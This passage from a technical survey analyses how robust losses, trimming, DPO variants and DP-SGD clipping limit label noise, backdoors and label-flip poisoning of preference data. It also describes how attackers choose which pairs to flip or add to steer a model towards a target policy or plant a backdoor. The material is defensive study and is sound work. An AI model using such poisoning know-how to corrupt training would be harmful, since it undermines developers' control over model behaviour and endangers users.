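Suppose a dataset contains many nearly identical photographs, of which 60% have the correct label and 40% have the same wrong one. A flexible model trained with cross-entropy has its lowest average loss when it gives the two labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Under mean absolute error the best probabilities are 1 and 0, so the minority label has no effect. Generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 falls in between, at about 0.79 and 0.21. If an attacker instead gives 60% of the photographs the wrong label, minimising any of the three losses gives that label the higher probability. Mean absolute error therefore resembles a majority vote, which an attacker can win by concentrating the poison on a small group of inputs.

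Generalised cross-entropy is only approximately symmetric. With ten classes and q = 0.7, its total over all labels always lies between 11.4 and 12.9. Zhang and Sabuncu used this narrow range to bound the harm from uniform noise. The clean loss of the best model under noise exceeds the lowest possible clean loss by at most

τ(K^(1−q) − 1) / (q(K − 1 − τK))

At 40% noise the bound is 0.11, while the worst possible loss for a single example is 1.43. At 80% noise the bound rises to 1.14, so close to that maximum that it guarantees almost nothing.

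A normalised loss divides an ordinary loss by its sum over all K labels, which makes it exactly symmetric because its values across the labels always sum to 1. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes another general way to make a loss symmetric and applies it to generalised cross-entropy. But exact symmetry can make training difficult. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026), normalised cross-entropy reached only 29.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, against 71.4% for ordinary cross-entropy. Practitioners therefore usually combine a normalised loss with a second one that trains faster.

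Asymmetric losses relax the condition. They only require that giving all the probability to the most common label for an input minimises the average loss. Mean absolute error meets this requirement and cross-entropy doesn't, as the 60/40 example shows. The weaker condition gives designers more losses to choose from, but it still depends on the correct label being the most common one.

Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, trace the underfitting of generalised cross-entropy to its non-convexity. They replace the softmax with a conversion from scores to probabilities that is matched to the loss, which makes training a convex problem in the scores. They report faster convergence and strong accuracy, especially with noisy labels. Convexity is a drawback for defending against poisoning, however, because an example's influence on training, though still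 bounded, can no longer fall as its fit gets worse, even when its label is wildly wrong.

### What the accuracies show

Hu and Ma compared many losses on the same networks, averaging three runs. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Patterned noise flips labels according to a fixed map between classes. The human labels come from three paid annotators per photograph. The dataset uses a wrong answer if any of the three gave one, which makes about 40% of the labels wrong. AUL is an asymmetric loss. BQF, Hu and Ma's own loss, combines a penalty on the classes other than the labelled one with comparisons between the labelled class and each of the others.

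| Loss | Clean | Uniform 40% | Uniform 80% | Patterned 40% | Human, about 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.4 | 58.1 | 19.2 | 73.6 | 61.8 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 89.3 | 82.3 | 26.3 | 72.8 | 75.3 |
| Normalised cross-entropy | 75.2 | 69.5 | 40.8 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Normalised cross-entropy + AUL | 91.1 | 86.1 | 55.7 | 77.2 | 79.5 |
| BQF | 91.6 | 87.6 | 64.7 | 81.1 | 81.8 |

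With 40% uniform label noise, generalised cross-entropy beats cross-entropy by 24 points, but it does slightly worse than cross-entropy when the same share of errors follows a fixed pattern. On CIFAR-100 with 40% patterned noise, both reach about 42% accuracy, while BQF reaches 60.3%. So newer losses can cope with some kinds of structured error, at least in their inventors' own tests. But an attacker can choose a more damaging pattern than those tested, and average accuracy over the whole test set may not reveal failures on a few chosen inputs.

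The gains are also smaller on some real data. On Clothing1M, a set of a million images in 14 categories with naturally occurring label errors, cross-entropy scored 67.95%, generalised cross-entropy 69.07% and the better of Hu and Ma's two losses 69.97%.

### Overfitting late in training

Hu and Ma also found that some robust losses only delay the damage from wrong labels. On CIFAR-100 and a version of it with human labels, networks trained with generalised cross-entropy or the combination with AUL improved quickly at first. Their test accuracy later levelled off or fell under several kinds of noise, which suggests that they had begun to memorise wrong labels.

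The pull formulas help explain this. Suppose the model has fitted the clean examples to p = 0.99 and still gives the wrong labels p = 0.01. A mislabelled example then pulls 99 times as hard as a clean one under cross-entropy, about four times as hard under generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7, and equally hard under mean absolute error. The clean examples pull very little because the model already fits them, so even a small pull from the wrong labels matters. Under generalised cross-entropy, that pull also grows as p rises, up to a peak at p = 0.41, so memorisation may speed up once it starts.

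This is consistent with the symmetry theorem, which compares models by their expected loss over unlimited data. A large network can fit each label in a finite training set separately, and if it fits them all, including the wrong ones, every loss discussed so far reaches its minimum. Developers can stop training early, but they need examples they know are correctly labelled to decide when.

### Dropping the worst-fitted examples

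Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a trimmed version of generalised cross-entropy that removes the remaining influence of poorly fitted examples. The loss is constant when p, the probability the model assigns to the given label, is at or below a cutoff, so those examples have a gradient of zero. They used a cutoff of 0.5. In a ten-class problem almost every example starts near p = 0.1, so applying the cutoff immediately would discard nearly the whole dataset. The model needs some training before its errors can help identify wrong labels. Zhang and Sabuncu alternate between training on the remaining examples and choosing again which ones to drop, so an example can return if the model later fits it better. The method is close to least trimmed squares, and in both, a bad early fit can lead to dropping the wrong examples.

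Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, studied two similar losses, both based on p, the probability the model assigns to an example's given label. The piecewise-zero loss is cross-entropy when p is above a cutoff and zero below it. The researchers use ordinary cross-entropy for the first pass through the data, then switch to this loss. The blurry loss is −p^γ log p, which lowers p instead of raising it when p is very small. With γ = 0.5, this happens below p = 0.135, and at p = 0.01 the example pushes its label's score down with strength 0.13.

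Pellegrino and colleagues measured how well the trained models helped to find label errors, using the F1 score, which is 1 when a method finds every error and raises no false alarms. With 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, cross-entropy scored 0.769, generalised cross-entropy 0.909 and the piecewise-zero loss 0.912. With 10% noise, the scores were 0.740, 0.773 and 0.794. The piecewise-zero loss has only a small advantage over generalised cross-entropy, and they tuned their own losses for each noise rate but used recommended settings for the others.

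The best cutoff on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.04 at 10% noise to 0.10 at 40%, so a defender who doesn't know the noise rate may choose a poor cutoff. With a second detection method on CIFAR-100, the piecewise-zero loss improved the score from 0.745 to 0.882 at 10% noise but reduced it from 0.920 to 0.886 at 40%.

### Three examples that the loss must handle

A partly trained classifier might receive three photographs. The first shows a common bird with the wrong label. The second shows a rare bird with the correct label, but the model confuses it with a common species. The third carries a backdoor trigger and the attacker's label, and the model has already learned the trigger. The table gives plausible values of p and the resulting pulls.

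| Photograph | p | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy (q = 0.7) | The same, trimmed at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0 |
| Correct but rare | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0 |
| Backdoor, learned early | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.093 |

Robust losses work best on examples like the first photograph. The model has learned what the bird looks like from many correctly labelled photographs of the same species, so p is low for the wrong label and the example has little effect. In experiments on CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, Pellegrino and colleagues found that models gave wrong labels lower probabilities than correct ones.

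The second photograph is treated exactly like the first, because cross-entropy, mean absolute error, generalised cross-entropy and the trimmed versions depend only on p. No choice of q or cutoff can separate two examples with the same p. Twenty photographs of the rare bird would have a combined pull of 19.8 under cross-entropy and 0.8 under generalised cross-entropy. Trimming would remove their pull entirely, and the model could then learn the species only if other examples raised p above the cutoff. Researchers have measured this kind of harm to rare groups in differentially private training, which also limits large gradients. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the loss, such as an independent check of the label.

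A robust loss reduces the influence of examples the model fits badly, but the model fits the third photograph well, so that photograph keeps most of its influence. In 2021 Yige Li and colleagues, who proposed a defence called anti-backdoor learning, reported that networks often learn backdoored images much faster than clean ones. A conspicuous trigger that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than the differences between species. Once the model has learned the trigger, generalised cross-entropy gives the poisoned photograph a weight of 0.93 and the rare bird a weight of 0.04. Starting with cross-entropy makes the problem worse, since the model may learn the trigger before training switches to the robust loss.

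Anti-backdoor learning treats low loss as a sign of poisoning. Early in training, it sets aside the small share of examples with the lowest loss, and later it trains the model to unlearn them. This can work when the trigger is common and easy to learn, but many clean examples are also easy to learn. If the method sets aside 1% of 50,000 photographs and the attacker planted only 50, at least 450 of the 500 set aside are clean. Poisoned photographs with correct labels may look like any other easy example, and an attacker who knows the rule can aim for a backdoor that the model learns at an ordinary pace.

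Robust losses are more likely to work against a backdoor that the model learns slowly. Before the model has learned the trigger, the rest of the photograph points to the true class, so p for the attacker's label may be as low as 0.01. Generalised cross-entropy then reduces the example's gradient by a factor of 25, which could raise the number of poisoned examples, k, that the attacker needs. The protection weakens as p rises, and there is no proof that any particular k is safe. Robust losses also conflict with anti-backdoor learning, because they give the most weight to well-fitted examples and anti-backdoor learning treats the best-fitted ones as suspicious. A defender who doesn't know how quickly the model will learn a backdoor can't tell which rule to use, and discarding examples at both extremes would remove rare cases and many easy, clean ones.

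## Robust losses for training on preference comparisons

After pretraining, developers shape an assistant's behaviour partly with comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. The annotator may be a person, another language model or a reward model (a model trained to score answers). An attacker who controls some of these labels can poison a pair by flipping its label, so that the worse answer counts as the preferred one. The text stays the same, so a filter that checks only the answers can't detect the change.

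### How a comparison trains the model

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It compares the current model π with a frozen copy of the starting model, π_ref. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the margin is

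h = β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))]

where β is a scaling constant, often about 0.1. The margin is positive when training has favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one, relative to the starting model. DPO turns it into a probability for the recorded preference, p = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), and uses the loss −log p. This is cross-entropy with two classes.

A pair's pull on h is therefore 1 − p, as in ordinary classification. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when h = 0, and approaches 1 when the model gives the label a probability near 0.

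If an attacker flips the pair, its loss becomes −log(1 − p), which pulls h down with strength p. The flip therefore changes the pull on h from 1 − p to −p, a difference of 1 for any value of p.

### Two corrections for random flips

Suppose that annotators flip preferences by chance at a known rate e, below one half. The conservative loss mixes in some of the flipped loss:

(1 − e)(−log p) + e(−log(1 − p))

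Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed a debiased loss in 2024, which subtracts the flipped loss instead:

[(1 − e)(−log p) − e(−log(1 − p))] / (1 − 2e)

The two terms −log p and −log(1 − p) have slopes −(1 − p) and p in h. Combining them gives the pulls:

- conservative: (1 − e)(1 − p) − ep = (1 − e) − p
- debiased: [(1 − e)(1 − p) + ep] / (1 − 2e) = (1 − e)/(1 − 2e) − p

Each correction just adds a constant to the plain pull of 1 − p. The table shows the result for e = 0.1.

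| p | Plain DPO | Conservative | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.225 |
| near 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.125 |

Let P be the probability that the model gives to the truly better answer. If labels are flipped at random with probability e, the average pull of plain DPO towards that answer is (1 − e)(1 − P) − eP = 1 − e − P, so training stops at P = 0.9 when e = 0.1. The debiased loss corrects this bias. Its average pull on the noisy labels is 1 − P, the same as that of plain DPO on clean labels. The conservative loss doesn't remove the bias. When e = 0.1, its average pull on the noisy labels is 0.82 − P, so training stops at P = 0.82, lower than with plain DPO.

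The debiased loss achieves this by raising the largest pull of a single pair from 1 to 1.125 at e = 0.1, while the conservative loss lowers it to 0.9. One flip changes the pull by 1/(1 − 2e) under the debiased loss, which is 1.25 at this e, compared with 0.8 under the conservative loss. The debiased figure rises to 2.5 at e = 0.3 and grows without limit as e approaches one half. The debiased loss also keeps pulling on pairs that the model already fits, so the loss of a single pair can fall without limit. It is correct on average when flips are random, but it increases the effect of each flip, which helps an attacker who chooses where to place them.

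Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, apply the same correction to a version of DPO that scores each segment of an answer separately. They argue that errors in these segment scores are more realistic than flips of the whole preference. That may be true of honest annotators, but an attacker can still flip whole preferences.

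### Training for a set of distributions

Distributionally robust methods define a set of distributions close to the training data and minimise the average loss under the worst of them, without assuming a flip rate. The protection depends on how the distributions in the set can differ from the training data.

In 2025 Xu and colleagues let the whole distribution of prompts, answers and labels vary. Their WDPO method measures the change by Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability must move and how far. Their KLDPO method uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. In practice KLDPO gives extra weight to pairs with above-average loss, the opposite of what a robust loss does. This makes sense if those pairs represent users who are underrepresented in the training data, but it is risky if their labels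 are flipped.

Dr. DPO, from Wu and colleagues, reduces the weight of badly fitted pairs. As Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, point out, its formula is a soft minimum of the losses and not a worst case:

−β′ log (average of exp(−loss/β′))

Here β′ is an adjustable constant. Dr. DPO is equivalent to choosing the most favourable reweighting of the pairs, with a penalty for moving far from equal weights. Since each pair's loss is −log p, its weight is proportional to p^(1/β′). Generalised cross-entropy with q = 1/β′ uses the same weights, so both losses have the same minimum over the full dataset. At β′ = 1, Dr. DPO is equivalent to mean absolute error and has the same weakness when the model fits the poisoned examples well.

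In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue that letting prompts and answers vary makes training too cautious, because the worst case can involve text that rarely occurs. Their method, DPO-PRO, varies only the label. It starts from a soft score q, such as the share of annotators who preferred the first answer, and allows any probability within √(ρq(1 − q)) of q, where ρ controls the width of the range. With ρ = 0.25, a model that prefers the first answer trains as if a score of 0.8 were 0.6 and a score of 0.99 were 0.94, so the method discourages confidence where annotators disagree.

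DPO-PRO offers little protection against an attacker who controls the score, because it allows for almost no uncertainty when the score is extreme. When each pair has only one yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1 and DPO-PRO is identical to plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers who want protection in that case replace 1 with 1 − ε and 0 with ε, where ε is a small constant.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, allow three things to vary: the shares of different groups in the data, the prompts within each group, and the labels. For the labels, the set lets at most a fraction ρ of the probability move to the opposite preference. The worst case has a simple form:

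−log p + ρ · max(h, 0)

When h is positive, TPO's loss is the conservative loss with e = ρ. It is lowest at h = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is about 2.2 for ρ = 0.1, whereas plain DPO's loss keeps falling as h rises. When h is negative, the worst case is that the recorded label is correct, so the loss is the same as plain DPO's. For a flipped pair that the model fits badly, the gradient with respect to h can therefore still have a magnitude of up to 1. TPO limits how confident the model becomes in a preference, but it doesn't reduce the maximum influence of a single pair.

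### Flipped preferences in the TPO experiments

Jian and Yang trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on comparisons of short social media texts and flipped between 10% and 40% of the training preferences. They chose the pairs to flip either at random or by picking those whose two answers the reward model scored furthest apart. For TPO, they turned off the protections for groups and prompts, so the test measured only its protection for labels.

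All methods lost accuracy as the flip rate rose. When flips were random, the debiased loss did best, as expected from its derivation, and TPO generally beat plain DPO and was competitive with Dr. DPO. When the attack targeted the clearest preferences, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates and TPO did best at higher ones.

Jian and Yang tuned every method on clean validation data, which a real defender may not have. They also didn't try values of e above 0.2 for the debiased loss, although the true rate went up to 0.4. They measured average accuracy on clean comparisons, which would not reveal a backdoor.

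### Removing the pairs whose flips would matter most

Yang and colleagues designed a defence specifically for adversarial flips. Their theory covers log-linear models, in which a fixed function turns each prompt and answer into a list of features ψ and training adjusts only the weights θ on those features. The probability of an answer is proportional to e^(θ·ψ). For each pair, let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. The margin is then

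h = β(θ·v − b)

where b comes from the frozen starting model and doesn't depend on θ.

A change in θ affects h at the constant rate βv. Because a flip always changes the pull by 1, it shifts the pair's gradient by βv throughout training. The length of this shift, s = β|v|, is the pair's impact score. A flip reverses v but doesn't change its length, so the defender can compute the correct scores from poisoned data before training begins. The same fact helps attackers, and Yang and colleagues used it in earlier work to choose which labels to flip.

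Pairs with similar answers have low scores. In the main experiment, 35,256 of the 160,000 pairs had a score of zero, probably because the program that computed the features cut off long texts before the answers differed. Flipping those pairs has no effect.

Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest with plain DPO. K is the defender's upper bound on k, the number of pairs the attacker controls. The method is not designed to identify the flipped pairs. Because the scores stay fixed, it also avoids the problem that bad early fits cause when trimming by loss.

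Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the pair ranked r a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ) if r is at most K, and a weight of 1 otherwise. The main experiment uses K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, so the top-ranked pair has a weight of 0.09, the pair ranked 24,000 has 0.30 and the pair ranked 48,000 has almost 1.

### What the guarantee covers

Let δ be the highest score left after trimming and S the sum of the K scores removed. At most K flipped pairs survive, and each shifts the summed gradient by at most δ, so they change the average over the remaining n − K pairs by at most

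Kδ/(n − K)

Removing clean pairs also changes the average gradient, by at most (Kδ + S)/n. The gradient therefore differs from that of plain DPO on the full clean dataset by at most the sum of the two terms, for any choice of flipped pairs with k ≤ K.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have a score of 1.5, the others have 0.5, and K = 100. Surviving flips can shift the average gradient by at most 0.056, and trimming itself can shift it by at most 0.2, for a total of 0.256. Under plain DPO, 100 flips can shift the average gradient by at most S/n = 0.15.

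Trim-K looks worse than no defence here, and always will under these formulas, because its bound contains S/n plus two other terms. It helps only when removing the clean pairs does much less harm than the bound allows, which depends on the data. Yang and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't rank the methods.

Dividing the gradient bound by the curvature μ of the loss gives a bound on how much the trained model can change. This bound requires the parameters to stay within some distance R of their starting values θ_ref, and it can be very loose because μ may be tiny. The tests therefore also include versions with a penalty, (λ/2)|θ − θ_ref|², that keeps the parameters near θ_ref. The penalty raises the curvature to μ + λ but adds an error of up to λR to the gradient.

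### Results against each attack

The main experiment used comparisons from Reddit and 384 features computed by a small frozen text encoder, so training adjusted only 384 numbers. Yang and colleagues flipped 48,000 of the 160,000 pairs (30%), selecting them in three ways. One attack selected pairs at random, and another selected those with the highest impact scores. A third, targeted attack selected pairs whose flips together pushed the model towards a policy (a rule for choosing answers) that the attacker wanted.

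The table gives the KL divergence from the policy that plain DPO learns on clean data, measured over 100 candidate answers for each of 5,000 held-out prompts. Lower is better. The defender knew the exact number of flips. The figures for random flips are averages over ten runs.

| Method | No attack | Random | Highest impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
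| Plain DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Debiased loss | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

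The debiased loss had the best result against random flips and the worst against the targeted attack, though both tests used the same flip rate and the correct value of e. This fits the calculation above, in which each flip at e = 0.3 has 2.5 times its effect under plain DPO. Dr. DPO also did badly against the targeted attack. Yang and colleagues suggest that once a model fits the flipped pairs, the clean pairs that contradict them have a high loss, so Dr. DPO gives them less weight.

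Trim-K was almost certain to succeed against the highest-impact attack, because it ranked the pairs in the same way as the attacker and so removed every flip. The remaining 0.018 comes from discarding clean information. Against the targeted attack, Trim-K removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, along with 27,768 clean ones. The flipped share of the data fell from 30% to about 25%, but the result was worse than with no defence.

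The penalty produced most of the reduction in divergence under the targeted attack, lowering it from 0.289 with plain DPO to 0.130. Trimming lowered it further to 0.118. The scores carry some information, because removing the same number of pairs at random gave a result about 0.009 worse.

The parameter distances are less encouraging. The starting point was midway between the clean solution and the attacker's target, which were 40.3 apart, so it was about 20.2 from the clean solution. Trim-K with the penalty finished 21.2 away, so by this measure not training at all would have been slightly better. WDPO and KLDPO had lower divergences from the clean policy than Trim-K under this attack, but their divergences were nearly as high without the attack.

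Smaller attacks favour plain DPO. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. With 5% of the pairs flipped, plain DPO had a divergence of 0.010 to 0.015 and the penalised methods 0.023 to 0.039. At 30% the order reversed, but trimming improved on the penalty alone by at most 0.004. (These figures compare only two answers per prompt, so they aren't comparable with the table.)

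### Choosing K, and models that learn their own features

The guarantee fails if K is smaller than the number of flips, and clean data is lost if K is too large. With no attack and K = 48,000, Trim-K had a divergence of 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K had 0.007. A defender who is unsure of K therefore has some reason to prefer Soft-Trim-K.

Data may not reveal the right value of K. Yang and colleagues fixed a targeted attack at 20% and chose K by comparing each result with the clean policy on held-out prompts, which a real defender could not do. Only 15 of the 36 selected values were at least as large as the true number of flips. For Trim-K without a penalty, removing nothing was the best choice by this measure in eight of nine runs. So a K large enough to make the guarantee valid often does not give the best model.

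The theory also doesn't extend to full language models, where training changes the features. A flip then shifts the gradient by an amount that depends on the current parameters, and the ranking can change during training. In a test with a small neural network on top of fixed features and 30% targeted flips, plain DPO had a divergence of 0.213, Trim-K 0.297 and Trim-K with the penalty 0.115. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps reduced the last figure to 0.106.

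### Attackers who add pairs

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study an attacker who adds new comparisons instead of flipping existing ones. The impact scores give no guarantee here, because the attacker also controls the answers and hence v. Nika and colleagues ask how many comparisons the attacker must add to bring the trained model within a chosen distance of the attacker's target policy. They assume the attacker knows the full training setup and can find a pair of answers with any desired difference in features.

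For DPO, their bounds depend on the size of the clean dataset and on the squared lengths of the parameter vectors of the target and starting policies. A short calculation shows why squares appear. Suppose that the attacker writes the entire dataset, and that training minimises the summed DPO loss plus the penalty (λ/2)|θ − θ_ref|². At the minimum, the pulls of the pairs balance the penalty:

λ(θ − θ_ref) = Σ (1 − p)βv

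Taking the dot product of both sides with θ − θ_ref gives

λ|θ − θ_ref|² = Σ h(1 − p)

The quantity h(1 − p) is at most about 0.28, because the pull shrinks as the margin grows. The attacker therefore needs at least 3.6λ|θ − θ_ref|² pairs, and a target twice as far from θ_ref needs four times as many. The debiased loss does not give this protection, because its pull never shrinks to zero.

Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO tends to stay closer to the starting policy than RLHF does when the attacker's target is far from that policy. This is somewhat reassuring if the attacker wants to change the model's behaviour everywhere. But a backdoor may require a much smaller change in the parameters, because the model has to behave differently only when the trigger is present.

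## Clipping and noise in differentially private training

A robust loss limits the derivative of an example's loss with respect to the model's output, but not the features that multiply this derivative, so a leverage point (an example with extreme features) can still dominate training. Clipping limits the length of the example's whole gradient, including the contribution from its features. DP-SGD, the standard way to train neural networks with differential privacy, combines clipping with random noise. Differential privacy bounds how much changing one example can alter the probability of any training outcome.

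### The algorithm

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave DP-SGD its usual form. The developer chooses a clipping norm C, a noise multiplier σ and an intended batch size B. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Sample a batch. Each of the n examples enters independently with probability q = B/n, so the batch holds about B examples.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each example in the batch separately.
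3. Clip each gradient to length C by replacing gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, |gᵢ|/C). Long gradients keep their direction, and short ones stay as they are.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add normally distributed noise to every coordinate of the sum, with mean 0 and standard deviation σC.
6. Divide by B and update the parameters: θ ← θ − (η/B)(sum + noise).

Clipping, in step 3, sets the only firm limit on how much an example can contribute. It depends on step 2 because the program can't clip one example's share after averaging it with the others. Sampling limits how often an example takes part, and noise makes small contributions hard to distinguish from chance.

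A privacy guarantee requires both clipping and noise. If gradients weren't clipped, they could have any length, and no fixed amount of noise would hide every possible example. Without noise, someone who knew the other examples and the batches could train the model with and without the example in question and check which result matched. Sampling lets the developer add less noise, though the guarantee doesn't depend on it. Abadi and colleagues proved that for a privacy level ε over T steps, σ only has to grow in proportion to q√T/ε, apart from a factor that depends on δ. This ε is the privacy parameter, where smaller is stricter, and is unrelated to the poisoned fraction. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, they calculated an ε of about 1.26.

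Abadi and colleagues already included poisoned data in their threat model, which allowed for an adversary who controls all the training records except one. This can happen when the public supplies the data. But they wanted to keep the remaining record secret from that adversary rather than to protect the model's behaviour.

### How far k examples can move one step

Suppose that k poisoned examples join a batch that otherwise stays the same. After clipping, each has a gradient no longer than C, so together they add at most kC to the length of the sum. If the attacker replaces k clean examples instead, each replacement can also remove a gradient of length C that pointed the opposite way. Dividing by B gives the largest possible change in the average clipped gradient:

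- k added examples: kC/B
- k replaced examples: 2kC/B

With a clipping norm of C = 1 and a batch size of B = 1,000, ten added examples can move the average gradient by at most 0.01 and ten replaced examples by at most 0.02, whatever text, image or label the attacker chooses.

In these formulas, k counts the poisoned examples in one batch. If an attacker instead controls k of the n training examples, a typical batch contains about kB/n of them, so the cap per step is kC/n on average. A full pass takes n/B steps, so the contributions add up to at most about kC/B times the learning rate. The size of the dataset cancels out, as it did for ordinary training, but clipping puts a fixed limit on how much each poisoned example can contribute.

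The cap limits the difference between two versions of a single step that start from the same parameters. After that step the two models differ, so even the clean examples have different gradients, which can shrink or enlarge the original difference. Capping each step therefore does not by itself cap the change in the trained model.

Some programs divide the noisy sum of clipped gradients by the number of examples actually drawn, b, instead of the intended number, B. Adding k examples then also dilutes the clean ones, and the largest change becomes 2kC/(b + k), which is nearly twice the change under a fixed divisor when k is small. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found a related privacy problem. The usual privacy proof covers the noisy sum before division. A divisor that depends on the data also rescales the noise, and in a model with many parameters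 the spread of the noise can reveal whether a record was present. They audited four published training methods, three of them built on Meta's Opacus library, on small image datasets and measured more leakage than the usual analysis allows. A divisor fixed in advance, without reference to the data, avoids both problems.

### One poisoned gradient among 99 clean ones

In a batch of 99 clean examples and one poisoned example, the clean gradients might each have length 0.5 early in training and point the same way, so they add up to 49.5. The poisoned gradient has length 50. Late in training, the model fits the clean examples well, and their gradients shrink to length 0.01 each. The table shows the poisoned example's share of the total length, with and without clipping at C = 1.

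| Stage | Clean total | Poison's share, unclipped | Poison's share, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 49.5 | 50% | 2% |
| Late | 0.99 | 98% | 50% |

Early in training, clipping makes the poisoned example's influence almost negligible. Later the example supplies half of the update again, because the cap stays at 1 while the clean gradients fall far below it. If its gradient points the opposite way from the clean gradients, it slightly outweighs all 99 clean examples together. Its gradient shrinks as the model learns to fit it, but by then the attacker has succeeded.

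Clipping also leaves the direction of a gradient unchanged. If k gradients of length C point in unrelated directions, their sum typically has a length of about C√k, so 100 of them add up to about 10C. An attacker who makes all 100 point the same way can reach 100C. Chance errors behave more like gradients in unrelated directions. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) measured per-example gradients at the start of training and found a similarity of 0.52 for clean examples and about 0 for randomly corrupted ones, where 1 means the same direction. If a trigger never occurs in clean data, the poisoned examples may supply nearly all of the gradient in the relevant direction, even when they contribute a small share of the total gradient length.

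### What the noise hides

Noise leaves the poison's contribution to the gradient intact, but it makes the outcome of training vary from run to run, so a small enough shift is hard to distinguish from that variation. In one step on the late batch above, with σ = 4, the noise along the poison's direction has a standard deviation of 4, much larger than the clean and poisoned gradients, which each have a length of about 1.

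Over T steps, a pull that keeps the same direction grows in proportion to T, while independent noise partly cancels out and grows only with √T. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2024) works this out exactly for linear losses, where an example's gradient never changes. Training draws the example about qT times, so its total pull is about qTC, and the total noise in that direction has a standard deviation of σC√T. The table uses q = 0.01 and σ = 4 and gives the total pull and the noise's standard deviation in units of C.

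| Steps | Total pull of one example | Standard deviation of the noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 40 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 400 | 0.25 |
| 160,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 2.5 |

For k examples that push the model in the same direction, the ratio of their combined shift to the standard deviation of the noise is kq√T/σ. At 10,000 steps, one example shifts the result by a quarter of a standard deviation, too little to detect in a single model. Twenty examples shift it by five standard deviations, far more than the noise alone would produce. To keep the ratio constant, σ has to grow in proportion to q√T, the same rule that Abadi and colleagues proved for privacy.

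The linear case is close to the worst one for the defender. Steinke and colleagues ran training 100,000 times with one constant gradient of length C and 100,000 times without it, with every other gradient set to zero. The constant gradient was about as easy to detect as the formula predicts. When the other gradients came from real photographs, it was much harder to detect in the final model. Clean data can also stop a steady pull from accumulating, because the opposing gradients from clean examples grow as the pull moves the parameters further. Clean examples don't oppose movement in directions they don't constrain, so the linear calculation may be more realistic there.

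### Clipping as a change of loss

In linear regression, an example's gradient has length |r| · |x|, where r is the residual and x is the input. Clipping to a maximum length C shortens the gradient when |r| exceeds C/|x|. *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) describes the result as training on a Huber loss with a separate threshold, C/|x|, for each example. An example with a larger input has a lower threshold, so its clipped gradient is never longer than C.

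This fixes the ordinary Huber loss's vulnerability to leverage points. In the earlier example, with ten clean points on a line and planted points at x = 1000, clipping at C = 10 works slightly better than capping input length. Six planted points move the slope only to about 0.78, and nine are needed to bring it close to 0. With many features, however, clipping has the same weakness as the cap, because the poisoned gradients can all point the same way.

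*Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (Song, Steinke and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the loss is a convex function of a single linear score, clipping each gradient is the same as replacing the steep parts of the loss with straight lines of slope C/|x|. For any C, training then moves toward the minimum of this modified loss, which may be a poor solution to the original problem. The paper constructs a two-class problem in which no gradient is longer than 1 and shows that with C below 1/4, the original loss stays above its minimum by a fixed amount, however much data there is.

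*Differentially private inference via noisy optimization* (2021) uses a loss whose gradient already has a maximum length, so the algorithm can add noise without clipping gradients.

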